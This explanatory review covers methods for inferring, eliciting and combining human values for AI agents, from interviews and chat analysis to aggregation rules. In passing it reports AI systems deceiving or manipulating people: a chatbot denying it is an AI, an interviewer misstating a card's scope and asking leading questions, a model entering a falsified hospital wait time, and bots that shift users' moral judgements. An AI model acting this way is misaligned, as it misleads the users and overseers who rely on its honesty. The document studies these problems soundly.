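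Liscio and colleagues suggest two explanations. First, the accuracy of the rankings depended mostly on how many reasons the program labelled correctly, and in such a small dataset no strategy improved the labels faster than another. Second, large distances between the two rankings were common, so they may not have identified especially informative people. A better measure might count only the pairs of values that the two rankings put in opposite orders, and treat values that a resident didn't mention as missing information. They also warn that a strategy that seeks the largest conflicts can select unusual or careless respondents, whose answers could mislead the program.

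In this experiment, the program received labels that annotators had already produced, and nobody questioned the residents. The researchers measured its progress on a separate group of participants whose labels it never received. The experiment therefore tested whether labels for people with large conflicts help the program interpret other people's reasons. It did not test whether asking someone a question improves the estimate for that person, which is the more obvious benefit of asking.

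An agent should probably keep both rankings until it can ask the resident. A reason is usually better evidence of what a resident had in mind, while the points show how much support they gave each option, which a single sentence may not reveal. The agent could limit its questions to conflicts that affect a decision. For example, it could ask the resident who mentioned only leadership whether they would still want decisions left to the market if this lowered their bills but meant nobody was clearly in charge.

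## Can an agent learn more by talking with people about their values?

An agent in a conversation can base each question on the previous answer, whereas everyone who takes a survey gets the same questions. One resident of Súdwest-Fryslân, for example, gave points to the market but wrote only about leadership. An agent could tell this resident that they seem to care more about somebody taking charge than about cost, and ask whether that is right. The resident might reply that they also expected companies to be cheaper, but had thought this too obvious to write down.

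The drawback is that the agent helps produce the evidence it learns from. Its questions influence which considerations come up, and the person may simply accept the wording of its summaries.

### Helping people to reflect

*Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* proposes that agents should record people's values and also help people think about them. Amber, the imaginary citizen whose inferred values differ from her society's, is taking part in an online debate about Covid-19 rules. To find out where the difference comes from, her agent can show her the values it found in her arguments, explain how it ranked them, or ask why she voted for a proposal. The paper recommends concrete questions like these over general ones about her values.

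If Amber's answers show that the value list is incomplete or that the program misreads her language, she and her agent can raise the problem with other citizens and their agents. Any change to the method must involve people. Amber's values may still differ from her society's, but she will have had a chance to correct the agent.

The paper did not test this proposal, and it notes that people could deliberately mislead their agents. When a group's ranking is designed to protect its most dissatisfied member, one false report can change the result considerably.

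Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, tested a similar idea with 30 people. In the first of two studies, 21 participants judged whether a character in a simple computer game behaved respectfully. The character moved around four orchards with different owners, and earned rewards for picking apples but none for collecting garbage. The system learned each participant's idea of respect in three steps:

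1. It sorted recorded games into groups of similar ones and showed the participant one game from each group. The participant said whether the character was respectful, and why.
2. A language model guessed which features the participant was paying attention to and suggested others to consider. The participant explained why each one did or did not matter.
3. The model estimated the probability that the participant would call each remaining game respectful, and asked about the one it was least sure of.

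The system measured uncertainty as 1 − |*p* − *q*|, where *p* is the probability of "respectful" and *q* the probability of "disrespectful". A game with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an uncertainty of 0.2, while one with 0.55 and 0.45 has an uncertainty of 0.9, so the system would ask about the second game.

Participants then labelled 50 new cases. Across this study and a smaller one about self-driving cars, the system predicted their labels 9–12% more accurately than a version that chose examples in the same way but left out the reflection. This suggests that reflection helps, but it isn't clear how. The model may have learned what participants already thought, or the dialogue may have given them a criterion that they then applied. Blair and colleagues hope for some of the second effect, because they believe people construct preferences about unfamiliar questions by reflecting on them.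 Asking participants to label the same cases before and after the dialogue would help to distinguish the two effects.

### Choosing the next question

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of language models as interviewers. GPT-4 had five minutes to learn what a person wanted in one of three tasks: recommending articles, judging when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and deciding which email addresses a website should accept. It asked some participants open questions, asked others yes-or-no questions, and invented examples for a third group to judge. Other participants wrote a paragraph describing what they wanted or labelled ready-made examples. The study had 388 participants in total.

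The model then predicted each person's answers to new cases. It predicted better after asking questions than after reading written descriptions in 6 of 10 comparisons, and yes-or-no questions gave better predictions than descriptions in all three tasks. In the bread task, though, the study was too small to establish an advantage. Participants generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing a description, and often found it easier.

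Written descriptions can fail because people don't foresee the cases that will matter. One participant wrote that email addresses should end in ".com" or "co.uk", but later accepted one that ended in ".edu". Open answers can also reveal distinctions that the question left out and that a plain yes would hide. For example, one participant approved of stealing bread from a large corporation to feed a family, but added that stealing to get back at the corporation would be wrong.

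Later researchers trained models to ask better questions. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) describes one such method, STaR-GATE, which teaches a model to seek more information when a task is ambiguous. *TO-GATE* (2025) penalises ineffective questions during training. It reports better results than earlier methods, but a language model played the user, and the paper notes that real people may behave somewhat differently. This limitation matters most for values, because Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 could imitate people well in the article and email tasks but not in the moral one.

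Training can also make a model less responsive to users' answers. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) measured how often different answers led to different next questions. On a set of competition mathematics problems, one model trained by reinforcement learning asked every user the same questions. Another model, CollabLLM, adapted its questions in 44% of cases, but it mostly asked generic questions about users' backgrounds or how they liked to learn, and it matched their preferences poorly.

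The paper's own method adapted in 39% of cases. It did better because it had learned which preferences tend to go together, so it could use one answer to guess several others, as one can with Schwartz's circle of values. Such guesses are more likely to be wrong about people with unusual combinations of values.

Choosing the most informative question also depends on people answering fairly consistently. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) argues that moral judgements may change over time, depend on the order of the questions and be very noisy. In simulations with such answers, carefully chosen questions sometimes did no better than random ones, or did worse. An agent should therefore repeat an important question later in a different form, even if it calculates that it already knows the answer.

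### Values that form during the conversation

Li and colleagues checked whether talking with the model had changed people's judgements. They compared the share of "yes" answers to each test question between people who had talked with the model and people who had written descriptions, and saw no effect. But this comparison would miss changes in opposite directions, because they would cancel out across the group.

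A more direct test did find a change. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to write advice about three real dilemmas and to complete a version of Schwartz's questionnaire each time. For the second dilemma, most participants first talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The rest read a fixed text that combined considerations from the same three models. The researchers told the chatbots to support people's reasoning without recommending a decision, and did not name any values in the instructions.

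Immediately afterwards, participants who had talked with a chatbot put more weight on personal interests, relative to social ones, than those who had read the text. The difference was 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale, depending on the chatbot, and came mainly from self-enhancement, which covers achievement and power. By the third dilemma, which everyone faced without a chatbot, the difference had almost disappeared. Participants' opinions of the chatbots did not predict how far their values shifted, so an agent probably couldn't detect the effect by asking people what they thought of the conversation.

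An agent that stored someone's ranking at the end of such a chat could mistake a passing emphasis for a lasting value. But people sometimes realise what matters to them only when somebody asks, so a change during an interview isn't always a distortion. To tell the difference, the agent could ask again a few days later, or a second interviewer could start from different considerations and see whether the person reaches the same view.

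### Moral Graph Elicitation

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) presents Moral Graph Elicitation, a method that uses interviews to collect values from many people and work out how those values fit together. Its purpose is to guide the training of a language model that serves everyone, which is more ambitious than learning what one user wants.

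They begin by defining a value, unusually, as a set of criteria that people often use together when choosing. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they include only criteria that matter for more than practical reasons. For example, someone picking a restaurant to reconnect with an old friend needs it to be open and wants it to allow for intimacy, but only the second criterion reflects something the person cherishes.

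A "values card" describes one value with a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to. Different ideals that share a name can therefore have separate cards. One honesty card concerns doubts about the evidence for a claim, another concerns phrasing that the listener could misunderstand, and a third concerns whether one's words feel authentic.

In the interview, each participant chose one of three questions that a user might put to ChatGPT. In the first, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what to do. In the second, a parent whose ten-year-old refuses to do his homework asks how to make him behave. In the third, a user asks what weapons the 6 January rioters used. Participants said what ChatGPT should consider in its answer, and a GPT-4 chatbot asked follow-up questions.

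If someone gave a slogan or a rule, the chatbot could ask what good thing the rule protects. It could also ask about a time when the person lived by the value, or about someone they admired for it. It then drafted a card, which the person could correct. If an existing card seemed to express the same value, the person saw that one instead. About 97% of participants arrived at a card.

To build the graph, GPT-4 then wrote short stories in which a fictional person moves from the value on one card to the value on another. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues define one value as wiser than another in a given context if somebody who learns to choose by the first no longer needs the second. This can happen because the wiser value clarifies what was important about the other, or balances it with something else that matters.

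In the parenting example, participants judged it wiser to ignite a child's curiosity than to instil discipline. Both values are meant to foster a sense of achievement, and curiosity seemed to do so better. Participants did not rank curiosity against a healthy family environment, because moving from one to the other means caring about something different rather than understanding the same thing better.

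When most participants agreed that one card was wiser than another in a context, the program drew an arrow from the other card to the wiser one. The resulting moral graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers found the leading values in each context using PageRank, an algorithm designed to rank web pages by the links between them. If people judge A wiser than B, and D wiser than A, the support for A also counts towards D.

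The 500 participants were representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation, and typically took 15 minutes. Of these, 89.1% felt the process represented them well, and 89% thought their value ended up in a fair position in the graph. About 70% said they had learned something about other people's values. Klingefjord and colleagues also ran two consultations, with 300 participants each, on Pol.is, a website where people vote on each other's statements. Moral Graph Elicitation scored higher on every question they compared.

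### Does "judged wiser" mean "should guide the model"?

The judgements in the graph are more informative than a count of favourite values, because participants considered a reason for moving from one value to another. The judgements also don't require participants to share a moral theory. For example, a parent who has given up strict discipline can recognise that encouraging curiosity comes closer to what they wanted all along.

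But participants were judging fictional people, in stories that GPT-4 had written to make each change in values look like a gain in wisdom. Some participants may have agreed because the stories were persuasive. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. They could test this by showing half the participants a story in which the same person's values change in the opposite direction.

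High ratings for fairness don't show that people endorsed the winning value over their own either. An appendix to the paper uses the 89% figure as evidence that they did. But participants were asked only whether their value had a fair position, and people can accept an election as fair while still preferring the candidate who lost.

Klingefjord and colleagues also argue that the graph brings out expertise. In the abortion case, they treated women who had had or considered an abortion as experts. "Informed Autonomy", the value these women expressed most often, rose in the PageRank results as more people took part, but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. This result is encouraging, but it concerns only one value, which appeared in just 22% of the 60 relevant interviews. Someone who regarded priests or doctors as the experts would also have looked for a different value.

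One published interview shows how a card can fail to capture what a person meant. The participant began by saying that life is sacred and that abortion is murder. After several questions about faith and personal experience, the chatbot asked whether consulting the Bible made them feel more confident and more aligned with their values. The participant said yes to both of these leading questions. The chatbot then produced a card called "Religious Adherence", which described ChatGPT helping users to follow their own religious beliefs and did not mention the unborn child.

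The participant accepted this for Christians but refused to encourage anyone to follow another religion. The chatbot replied twice that the card concerned only its conversations with this participant, although the study was collecting cards for a graph that would guide a model for everyone. The participant finally answered "Yes but only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot ended the interview without adding that condition to the card.

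*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), which builds on this work, presents it as a strength that the method filters out slogans such as "pro-life" and reveals the criteria behind them. That can help when people are repeating a phrase they have hardly thought about. In this interview, though, the filter removed the participant's main moral claim. A graph built from such cards will show less conflict than exists among the people who contributed to it.

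Even an accurate graph would describe what most participants consider wise for a person, and a language model may need different values. Klingefjord and colleagues give the example of therapy, where the ideal role for an AI may differ from a human therapist's. They left training a model for later work, so the study doesn't show whether people would want advice based on the graph. For now, the study supports using the graph, with the reasons for each arrow shown, to propose values that people can examine and reject.

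### Inferring values from a month of casual chat

An agent could avoid leading questions about values by not asking about values at all. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) describes a study in which 20 people in their twenties chatted with "Day", a bot that ran on Claude Sonnet 4. Its instructions were to talk like a curious friend, and they did not mention values. Participants sent an average of 159 messages over about 24 days, on subjects from gaming to exhaustion at work.

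Participants also completed the 57-item version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire, answering each item on a scale from 1 to 6. A language model then read their chats and answered the same items on their behalf. In a two-hour interview, participants examined the results and the model's reasons for its answers.

The model gave the same answer as the participant 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. Two people picking numbers from 1 to 6 at random would come within one point of each other 44% of the time, and a program that always answered 4 would be within one point of every 3, 4 or 5. Across the values, the correlation between the two sets of scores was about 0.58, which is a moderate match.

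The table shows the results for six of the nineteen values. The weighted version of kappa gives partial credit for near misses.

| Value | Answers within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 79.4% | 0.41 |
| Self-direction in thought | 74.6% | 0.01 |
| Humility | 58.7% | 0.48 |
| Tradition | 54.0% | 0.15 |
| Societal security | 54.0% | 0.08 |
| Power over resources | 49.2% | 0.11 |

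For self-direction in thought, the model's ratings were usually close to the participants' own, but kappa was near zero. This is probably because most participants gave this value similar, high ratings, so the model could come close by rating everyone highly, without learning who cared about it more. The questionnaire is also an imperfect standard here, because participants' answers to the three items on this value were barely consistent with each other.

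The model tended to rate self-direction too high and tradition too low. Yun and colleagues suspect that this bias came from its training data. The chats may also have contributed, since only 6% of the topics that the program extracted from them concerned culture, compared with 23% about other people. The model sometimes gave a value a low rating because the subject had never come up. For example, it gave the security of society a 2 for a participant who had rated it 5. It could likewise underrate tradition for someone who keeps their family's customs without ever discussing them.

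The model also inferred too much from small details. It concluded that one participant did not care about wealth, partly because he had mentioned a cheap but good kebab. Another participant enjoyed provoking reactions from the bot, and the model took this as a sign that he wanted power over people.

### Why conviction is not accuracy

At the end of the study, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI can understand human values. But when they compared two unlabelled charts of their values, one from the questionnaire and one from the model, 15 thought the questionnaire's chart represented them better. So at least eight of the 13 who agreed preferred the questionnaire's chart.

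People can also recognise themselves in descriptions that have little to do with them. The researchers had a model answer questions in each participant's voice, using either the participant's chats, their questionnaire scores, random values or the opposite of their views. On two general questions about wealth and community, participants still gave the answers based on random values an average of about 3.5 out of 6 for sounding like them. Some said these answers were pleasant or general enough to fit anyone. One participant gave the top score to both the answer based on his chats and the one based on opposite views, explaining that the two did not contradict each other.

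The model's explanations also persuaded people. The participant who had rated societal security at 5 read in the model's explanation that he never talked about it, and began to think the model was right. Other participants changed their minds for sensible reasons. One realised she had misread some items about leadership, which the model had interpreted correctly. An agent can't tell these cases apart just by seeing that the person now agrees with it.

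A better test would be to predict choices the person has not yet made. The agent could also ask for the person's view before revealing its guess. Yun and colleagues recommend explanations that include reasons against a conclusion, show how uncertain it is and link to the messages it is based on, to make it easier for people to disagree.

### Privacy and manipulation

A month of friendly conversation can reveal more than people intend. One participant said that the chatbot, Day, had seemed like a person while "in the background" it "was taking notes". In one published exchange, Day denied being an AI. Although 14 of the 20 participants did not feel uneasy about seeing their own chats analysed, 17 worried about companies using the technology to build value profiles. Many wanted an accurate profile of their values for themselves but a more selective one for employers, friends or family.

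The people they talked about had no say at all. One participant discussed her mother's politics and another described his roommate's habits. Such details would be enough to start a profile of someone who had never used the bot. Li and colleagues raise a related concern that a little information about a user may be enough to predict many other personal characteristics. Yun and colleagues want people to be able to see and limit what a system infers about them and others, and to withdraw their consent. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* likewise calls for consent to the process and a way to dispute its results.

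A profile that helps an agent serve someone could also help it influence them. Yun and colleagues use the term "weaponized empathy" for a system that seems caring and understanding while steering the user towards somebody else's goal. For instance, a wind company could present its turbines to residents who value tradition as a continuation of Frisian windmills, and to those who value cost-effectiveness as a way to lower bills.

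Yun and colleagues did not test whether such profiles make persuasion more effective, but chatbots can change moral judgements even without them. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which five-minute chats with a bot instructed to shift people's moral judgements had effects that lasted two weeks. Neutral chats had no effect. Participants found the two kinds of bot about equally likeable and convincing, so they could not rely on those impressions to protect them from being influenced.

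A municipality that interviewed its residents could reduce these risks by letting them read, correct and delete their profiles, and by removing what they said about other people. It should also keep the profiles away from anyone campaigning for one of the energy plans, including its own press office.

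## How can the values of many people guide one agent?

An agent that advises a town on energy policy has to turn hundreds of value systems into one recommendation, because the town can have only one policy. Residents who share a list of values still rank those values differently, and some residents differ on what the values mean. The agent needs a rule for combining their value systems, and two reasonable rules can lead to different policies for the same residents.

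Combining many people's values resembles counting votes, which researchers have long studied as social choice. Abia, Serramia and Alonso (2025) explain in *Finding our common moral values* why the usual voting rules are not enough. Those rules treat the options as fixed, but people may interpret the same value differently, so the agent may have to combine these interpretations, or groundings, as well as people's rankings of the values. The combined ranking also has to lead to acceptable decisions.

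### Finding the closest value system

Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, look for the value system that is closest to everyone's, extending a method that some of them introduced in 2022. Let *x*ᵢⱼ be the number that person *i* gives to value *j*, such as a weight or a position in a ranking. Let *x*ⱼ be the group's number for that value, and *s*ᵢ the influence of person *i*. The program chooses the group's numbers to make this total as small as possible:

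∑ᵢ ∑ⱼ *s*ᵢ |*x*ᵢⱼ − *x*ⱼ|ᵖ.

The exponent *p* determines how much large gaps matter. When *p* is 1, a gap twice as large counts twice as much. When *p* is 2, it counts four times as much, and when *p* is 10, about a thousand times as much. As *p* grows without limit, only the largest gap matters.

Suppose Anna gives sustainability a weight of 0.2, Bram gives it 0.3 and Carla gives it 0.9. Each gives the rest of their weight to cost-effectiveness, and all three have equal influence.

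| *p* | Group's weight for sustainability | Anna's gap | Bram's gap | Carla's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| No limit | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

With *p* = 1, the result is the median, 0.3. Raising the result above 0.3 would bring it closer to Carla but further from both Anna and Bram. With *p* = 2, the result is the mean. As *p* approaches infinity, the result approaches the midpoint between the two most extreme people, where Bram's opinion has no effect. As *p* rises from 1 towards infinity, Carla's distance from the result shrinks from 0.60 to 0.35, but the sum of all three people's distances grows from 0.70 to 0.95.

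Lera-Leri and colleagues call the result for *p* = 1 utilitarian, because it gives the group the smallest total gap, and the limiting result egalitarian, because it helps the person who is worst off. Both labels fit only if a person's gap measures how badly off they are, which is doubtful. *Finding Our Moral Values* (Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) recommends the egalitarian rule for decisions such as replacing stairs with ramps, which only a few people need, but need badly. But a wheelchair user may rank general values much as their neighbours do, and the formula would then give them no extra protection.

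A gap between weights also matters only if it changes a decision. Suppose a heat network is better than gas boilers for anyone whose weight for sustainability is above 0.4. Two of the three people, Anna and Bram, then prefer boilers. The group's weight for *p* = 1 also leads to boilers, but the other two results lead to the heat network. If the threshold were 0.6, all three rules would lead to boilers. Abia Alonso and colleagues therefore propose measuring the distance between the decisions that value systems lead to, instead of the distance between the value systems. They have not yet built a method for this.

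### False reports

Carla might exaggerate to pull the result towards her own view. If she claims a weight of 1.0 instead of 0.9, the mean rises from 0.47 to 0.50 and the midpoint from 0.55 to 0.60, but the median stays at 0.3. She cannot gain by lying when the median is used, because any number above 0.3 leaves the result unchanged and any number below 0.3 moves it further from what she wants.

Bram can also gain under the limiting rule. His honest answer has no effect on the midpoint, but if he claims a weight of 0, the midpoint falls from 0.55 to 0.45, which is closer to his real weight of 0.3.

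The difference between the rules grows with the size of the group. Among 876 residents, an exaggeration of 0.1 would move the mean by only about 0.0001, but it would still move the midpoint by 0.05 if it came from the most extreme resident. The midpoint does most for the worst-off person, but it is also the rule that people can influence most by exaggerating.

The median is guaranteed to resist lying only when the group is choosing a single number. With three or more values, the separate medians may not add up to 1. Rescaling them makes each value's final weight depend on the others, so someone could raise one value by understating another.

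### How much the choice of *p* matters

Lera-Leri and colleagues tested their method on 34 countries in the European Values Study, a large survey. They set each country's weight for religiosity to the share of its people who considered religion important, and gave the remaining weight to "permissiveness". This measure is crude, since someone can be indifferent to religion and strict about divorce. The researchers present the test as a simplified illustration. The table shows the combined weight for religiosity.

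| *p* | All countries count equally | Countries count by population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 |
| No limit | 0.580 | 0.580 |

When countries are weighted by population, permissiveness ranks first for *p* = 1 and *p* = 2. The result for *p* = 2 is an average over people, so it means slightly less than half the population of these countries considered religion important. Religiosity still ranks first from *p* = 3 upwards.

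In the limit, population has no influence. The result of 0.580 is the midpoint between Georgia, at 0.94, and Czechia, at 0.22, so Germany has no effect on it despite having more than 80 million people.

The choice of *p* also changed what the values meant. The researchers combined people's judgements of divorce and of same-sex couples as parents, on a scale from −1 to 1. When they weighted each country by its population, people who did not consider religion important had a combined judgement of same-sex parents of 0.19 for *p* = 1 but −0.08 in the limit. An agent that used the second figure to represent permissiveness would mildly disapprove of same-sex parents.

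Lera-Leri and colleagues also combined the value systems of 795 participants in the Súdwest-Fryslân consultation. With *p* = 1, cost-effectiveness and landscape tied for first place, and the other three values tied behind them. With *p* between 2 and 10, cost-effectiveness ranked first and landscape second. As *p* approached infinity, all five values tied, probably because each value was ranked first by at least one participant and last by another. A council that chose the limiting rule out of concern for minorities would therefore not learn which values its residents prioritise.

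Combining the residents' groundings, or tables of links between values and options, worked poorly at both extremes of *p*. The tables contained fewer than three links each on average, apparently because they recorded only the values that the resident had mentioned. For *p* = 1, the combined table keeps a link only if a majority of residents have it. Even the most common link, between leadership and the municipality-led plan, appeared in only 45.2% of the tables, so the combined table linked no value to any option. As *p* grows without limit, every possible link scores 0.5. The mean was more useful because it gave the share of residents who had made each link.

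The same *p* can favour minorities more in one dataset than in another. In the Dutch data, a *p* of about 3 gave results halfway between the two extremes, while in the European data the halfway point lay between 2 and 3. Lera-Leri and colleagues advise decision-makers to plot these distances before choosing a *p*. A plot can show a council how much a given *p* favours unusual opinions, but the council still has to judge how much it should favour them.

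Abia Alonso and colleagues suggest an intermediate *p* to compensate for lower participation among poorer people. This would help only if poorer people's values differed a lot from everyone else's, and it would help a rich person with unusual values just as much. Giving participants from under-represented groups a larger *s*ᵢ would address the problem more directly.

### When people mean different things by a value

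Averaging people's interpretations of a value can produce one that nobody holds. Lera-Leri and colleagues give the example of funerals, where wearing black shows respect in Western cultures and wearing white does so in some Asian ones. Suppose one group scores black at 1 and white at −1 for respect, and an equally large group does the reverse. The average is 0 for both colours, so the agent would conclude that the colour of clothes doesn't matter at a funeral, which neither group believes.

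Abia and colleagues describe two people who both rank security first. One wants strict gun control, and the other wants people to own guns for self-protection. Their combined ranking also puts security first, but both may feel unrepresented by how the agent acts on it.

One remedy is to split the value into "public security" and "personal security", so that the disagreement becomes a difference in ranking. This requires revising the value list and estimating everyone's rankings again. Abia Alonso and colleagues also suggest that people discuss their definitions before anyone combines their rankings. They cite research that found even incomplete discussions can lead people to agree on what a dispute is about. A citizens' panel could go further and draft a shared value system itself, which would save a small town the cost of detailed surveys. But discussion can push a group towards conformity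 or more extreme views, and a different panel might reach a different result.

### Keeping several value systems

An agent can also keep more than one value system. With two, Anna and Bram could share a weight of 0.25 for sustainability and Carla could keep her 0.9. The largest gap would then be 0.05, compared with 0.35 under the best single compromise.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learn such groups from people's choices. Everyone shares one grounding, and each group has its own weights. The program assigns each person to the group whose weights best predict that person's choices. It then adjusts the weights and the grounding to fit the new groups better, and repeats both steps. It occasionally adds or removes a group at random, because otherwise it could get stuck in a poor division.

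Two measures help to decide how many groups to keep. Representativeness is the average share of a person's choices that their group's value system predicts. Conciseness is how often the two most similar groups would choose differently. The program looks for a high value of

conciseness / (1 − representativeness).

For the Swiss train travellers, two groups had the best score. But using two groups predicted 81.5% of choices, less than one percentage point more than a single value system, so the researchers preferred three. That seems sensible, but it means the number of groups was partly their judgement. The program's output was little help, because it always used as many groups as they allowed, up to 12.

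In 2026, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues extended the method to sequences of actions, with a separate policy for each group. During training, people compare examples of behaviour from the current policies, because rewards that fit earlier comparisons may fail on new behaviour. They say which example they prefer and which serves each value better.

The tests used only simulated people. For 15 firefighters with five different sets of weights, the program usually found four groups and predicted 96.8% of their preferences. For 28 drivers with 14 sets of weights, it found between four and six groups and predicted 90.8%. An earlier version that did not ask questions during training predicted 91.5% for the firefighters and 77.1% for the drivers. Even the better version sometimes learned two groups with different weights but the same policy.

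These methods put everyone in a group whether or not they accept its value system. In *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, people instead set limits on how far the group's weights and grounding may differ from their own. The program connects people whose value systems are within each other's limits. In each round, each person's proposed value system moves towards their connections' proposals and back towards its own starting point. The pull back is strongest for the values the person cares about most. If two proposals drift too far apart, the program breaks the connection. People who stay connected, directly or through others, end up with a shared value system, and anyone left alone keeps their own.

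The researchers applied this to the 876 residents of Súdwest-Fryslân who had given reasons. The narrowest limits produced 45 groups, many with only one member, and the widest produced a single group. An intermediate setting produced eight groups and cut the average distance between members' weights from 0.25, when everyone was in one group, to 0.08. But the researchers calculated the limits from the distances between residents and gave everyone the same ones, so the test doesn't show what residents would accept or refuse.

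Better fit alone is weak evidence for a particular way of dividing people into groups, because smaller groups nearly always fit their members better and a separate group for each person would fit perfectly. A more useful test is whether the agent can treat the groups differently. A travel app can recommend fast trains to one group and cheap trains to another. A municipality can sometimes choose different policies for different villages, but it has to make many decisions for everyone. One of the eight groups ranked becoming a major energy supplier first, and another ranked it last.

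If the council combines the groups' value systems, it faces the earlier choice again. In the example, averaging the two groups' value systems gives sustainability a weight of 0.575 if each group counts equally and 0.47 if each person counts equally.

### What entitles the result to guide an agent?

An accurate summary of what people value isn't enough to determine what an agent should do, and choosing a rule for combining their values is itself a moral decision. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that in high-stakes settings, a rule may not be justified just because it can predict people's answers, and the public or an institution may need to approve it.

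The case for following the majority is that more people get a decision close to what they want, and that the median gives them little reason to lie about their views. But the same people can lose every time. If most of the town thinks like Anna and Bram, Carla's views will have no effect on decisions about energy, parking or housing.

A higher *p* gives Carla some influence, but it protects people with unusual opinions, not necessarily vulnerable people. In the European data, raising *p* moved the result towards Georgia and made it less favourable to same-sex parents, who are a minority. The survey recorded opinions about these families, not what they would lose if an agent acted on those opinions. Rights that the aggregated result cannot override would protect them better than any choice of *p*.

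In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel offers a way to justify such rights. He argues that the main task is to find fair principles for AI that people can endorse on reflection despite their moral disagreements, rather than to discover which morality is true. He considers three ways to find them. People with different beliefs might already agree on some principles, such as human rights. They might choose principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. Or they might combine their views through a democratic procedure.

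This explains why someone on the losing side might still accept an agent's decision. It is less help in choosing *p*, because philosophers disagree about what people would choose behind the veil. John Rawls, who made the idea famous, thought they would give priority to the worst-off, while the economist John Harsanyi thought they would choose the highest average welfare. Broad principles also seldom determine specific decisions, such as where a town should put its turbines.

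*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that an AI system should meet standards that suit its social role, negotiated and agreed on by the people it affects, rather than aim to satisfy everyone's combined preferences. For an agent that advises a council, these standards might include stating the costs of every plan, treating all villages alike and explaining how it combined the residents' rankings. People who disagree about sustainability could accept all of these standards, but the council would still have to choose a plan. A wind company might also have far more influence over the negotiations than a village.

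All these approaches have difficulty representing people who are absent from the data. Abia Alonso and colleagues report that 137,622 people, about 6.5% of residents, voted on Paris's participatory budget in 2023, and that low turnout in such votes tends to favour wealthier citizens. They cite work by Serramia and colleagues, who combined participants' votes with an estimate of the whole society's values and found budgets that largely satisfied both participants and non-participants. Such an estimate needs evidence about people who did not vote, for instance from a random sample of residents.

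In Súdwest-Fryslân, 1,376 people took part, but Lera-Leri and colleagues combined the value systems of only 795 of them. The other 581, and residents who never opened the survey, have no influence on the result, whatever the value of *p*. The municipality could interview some of these people, then repeat the calculation with several values of *p* and different weights for under-represented groups. If the same plan came first each time, the council could adopt it without settling the dispute between majority and minority. If different plans came first, elected councillors should choose between them publicly and explain why, so that residents who lose out know whom to hold responsible.

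## Do agents act on the values they are given?

An agent can pass a test of whether it recognises people's values and still fail to act on them. Suppose the council chooses a value system that puts fairness first and gives it to an agent that awards home insulation grants. The agent might correctly label every appeal to fairness in residents' comments and still pay whoever applies first, which favours people who are good with forms.

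*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes a case in which a model often acted against its own advice. Dana works in a hospital's administration office. The average wait in the emergency room was 38 minutes, but the hospital earns a bonus if the figure is below 30, and the bonus pays for three jobs, including Dana's. When asked what Dana should do, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small language model, consistently answered that she should enter 38 minutes. When the prompt put the model in Dana's place and asked only for the letter of an option, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs.

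### Four ways to use a value list

A council can use its list of values to choose norms for the agent to obey. *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations* (2017) treats a norm as supporting a value if the norm's goal promotes that value. Each value is given a number based on how much people prefer it, and a set of norms is scored by adding up the numbers for the values it supports. If landscape is worth 3 and cost-effectiveness 2, a ban on turbines near villages scores 3 and a duty to accept the cheapest bid scores 2. Because the score depends on a norm's goal, a badly drafted ban scores the same as a well-drafted one with the same goal.

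In reinforcement learning, a designer can instead give each value its own reward function. An agent that controls a building's heating might receive one reward for comfort and another for saving energy. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends this because it keeps trade-offs visible and lets designers set a minimum for one value, such as a temperature the flats must never fall below, even to save energy. According to the review *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), most researchers who try to build ethical agents with reinforcement learning use either separate rewards or inverse reinforcement learning.

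The simplest way to give a language model values is to state them in its instructions, for example by telling it to answer as someone who cares strongly about protecting nature. Developers can also train the model on examples that express a value. To teach honesty, they might show it many pairs of replies, one admitting uncertainty and the other bluffing, and adjust it to prefer the first.

### Controlling how strongly a model expresses a value

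Residents hold values to different degrees, so an agent that represents them needs to reflect how strongly they hold each value. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether instructions can control how strongly a model expresses a value. This required a reliable way to score how strongly a text supports or opposes a value, on a scale from −10 to 10. When language models scored texts directly, scores for the same text switched between support and opposition 48% of the time, depending on the model. Having the models rank texts against each other cut this to 29%. In the main experiment, a model therefore ranked each reply among five reference texts with known scores, and a formula converted the rankings into a score.

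The experiment covered ten models, 500 prompts and 32 values. Each model was instructed to answer as a person who strongly values, slightly values, slightly rejects or strongly rejects something. The answers from Phi-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet changed little, especially when the models were told to reject a value. Those from Grok-4, Gemma-3, Gemini-2.5 and GLM-4 changed most, and these models would even argue against benevolence and universalism. The size of the change also depended on the value. Conformity hardly changed in either direction, while hedonism was easy to strengthen and hard to weaken. Security mostly weakened, because the models already expressed it strongly.

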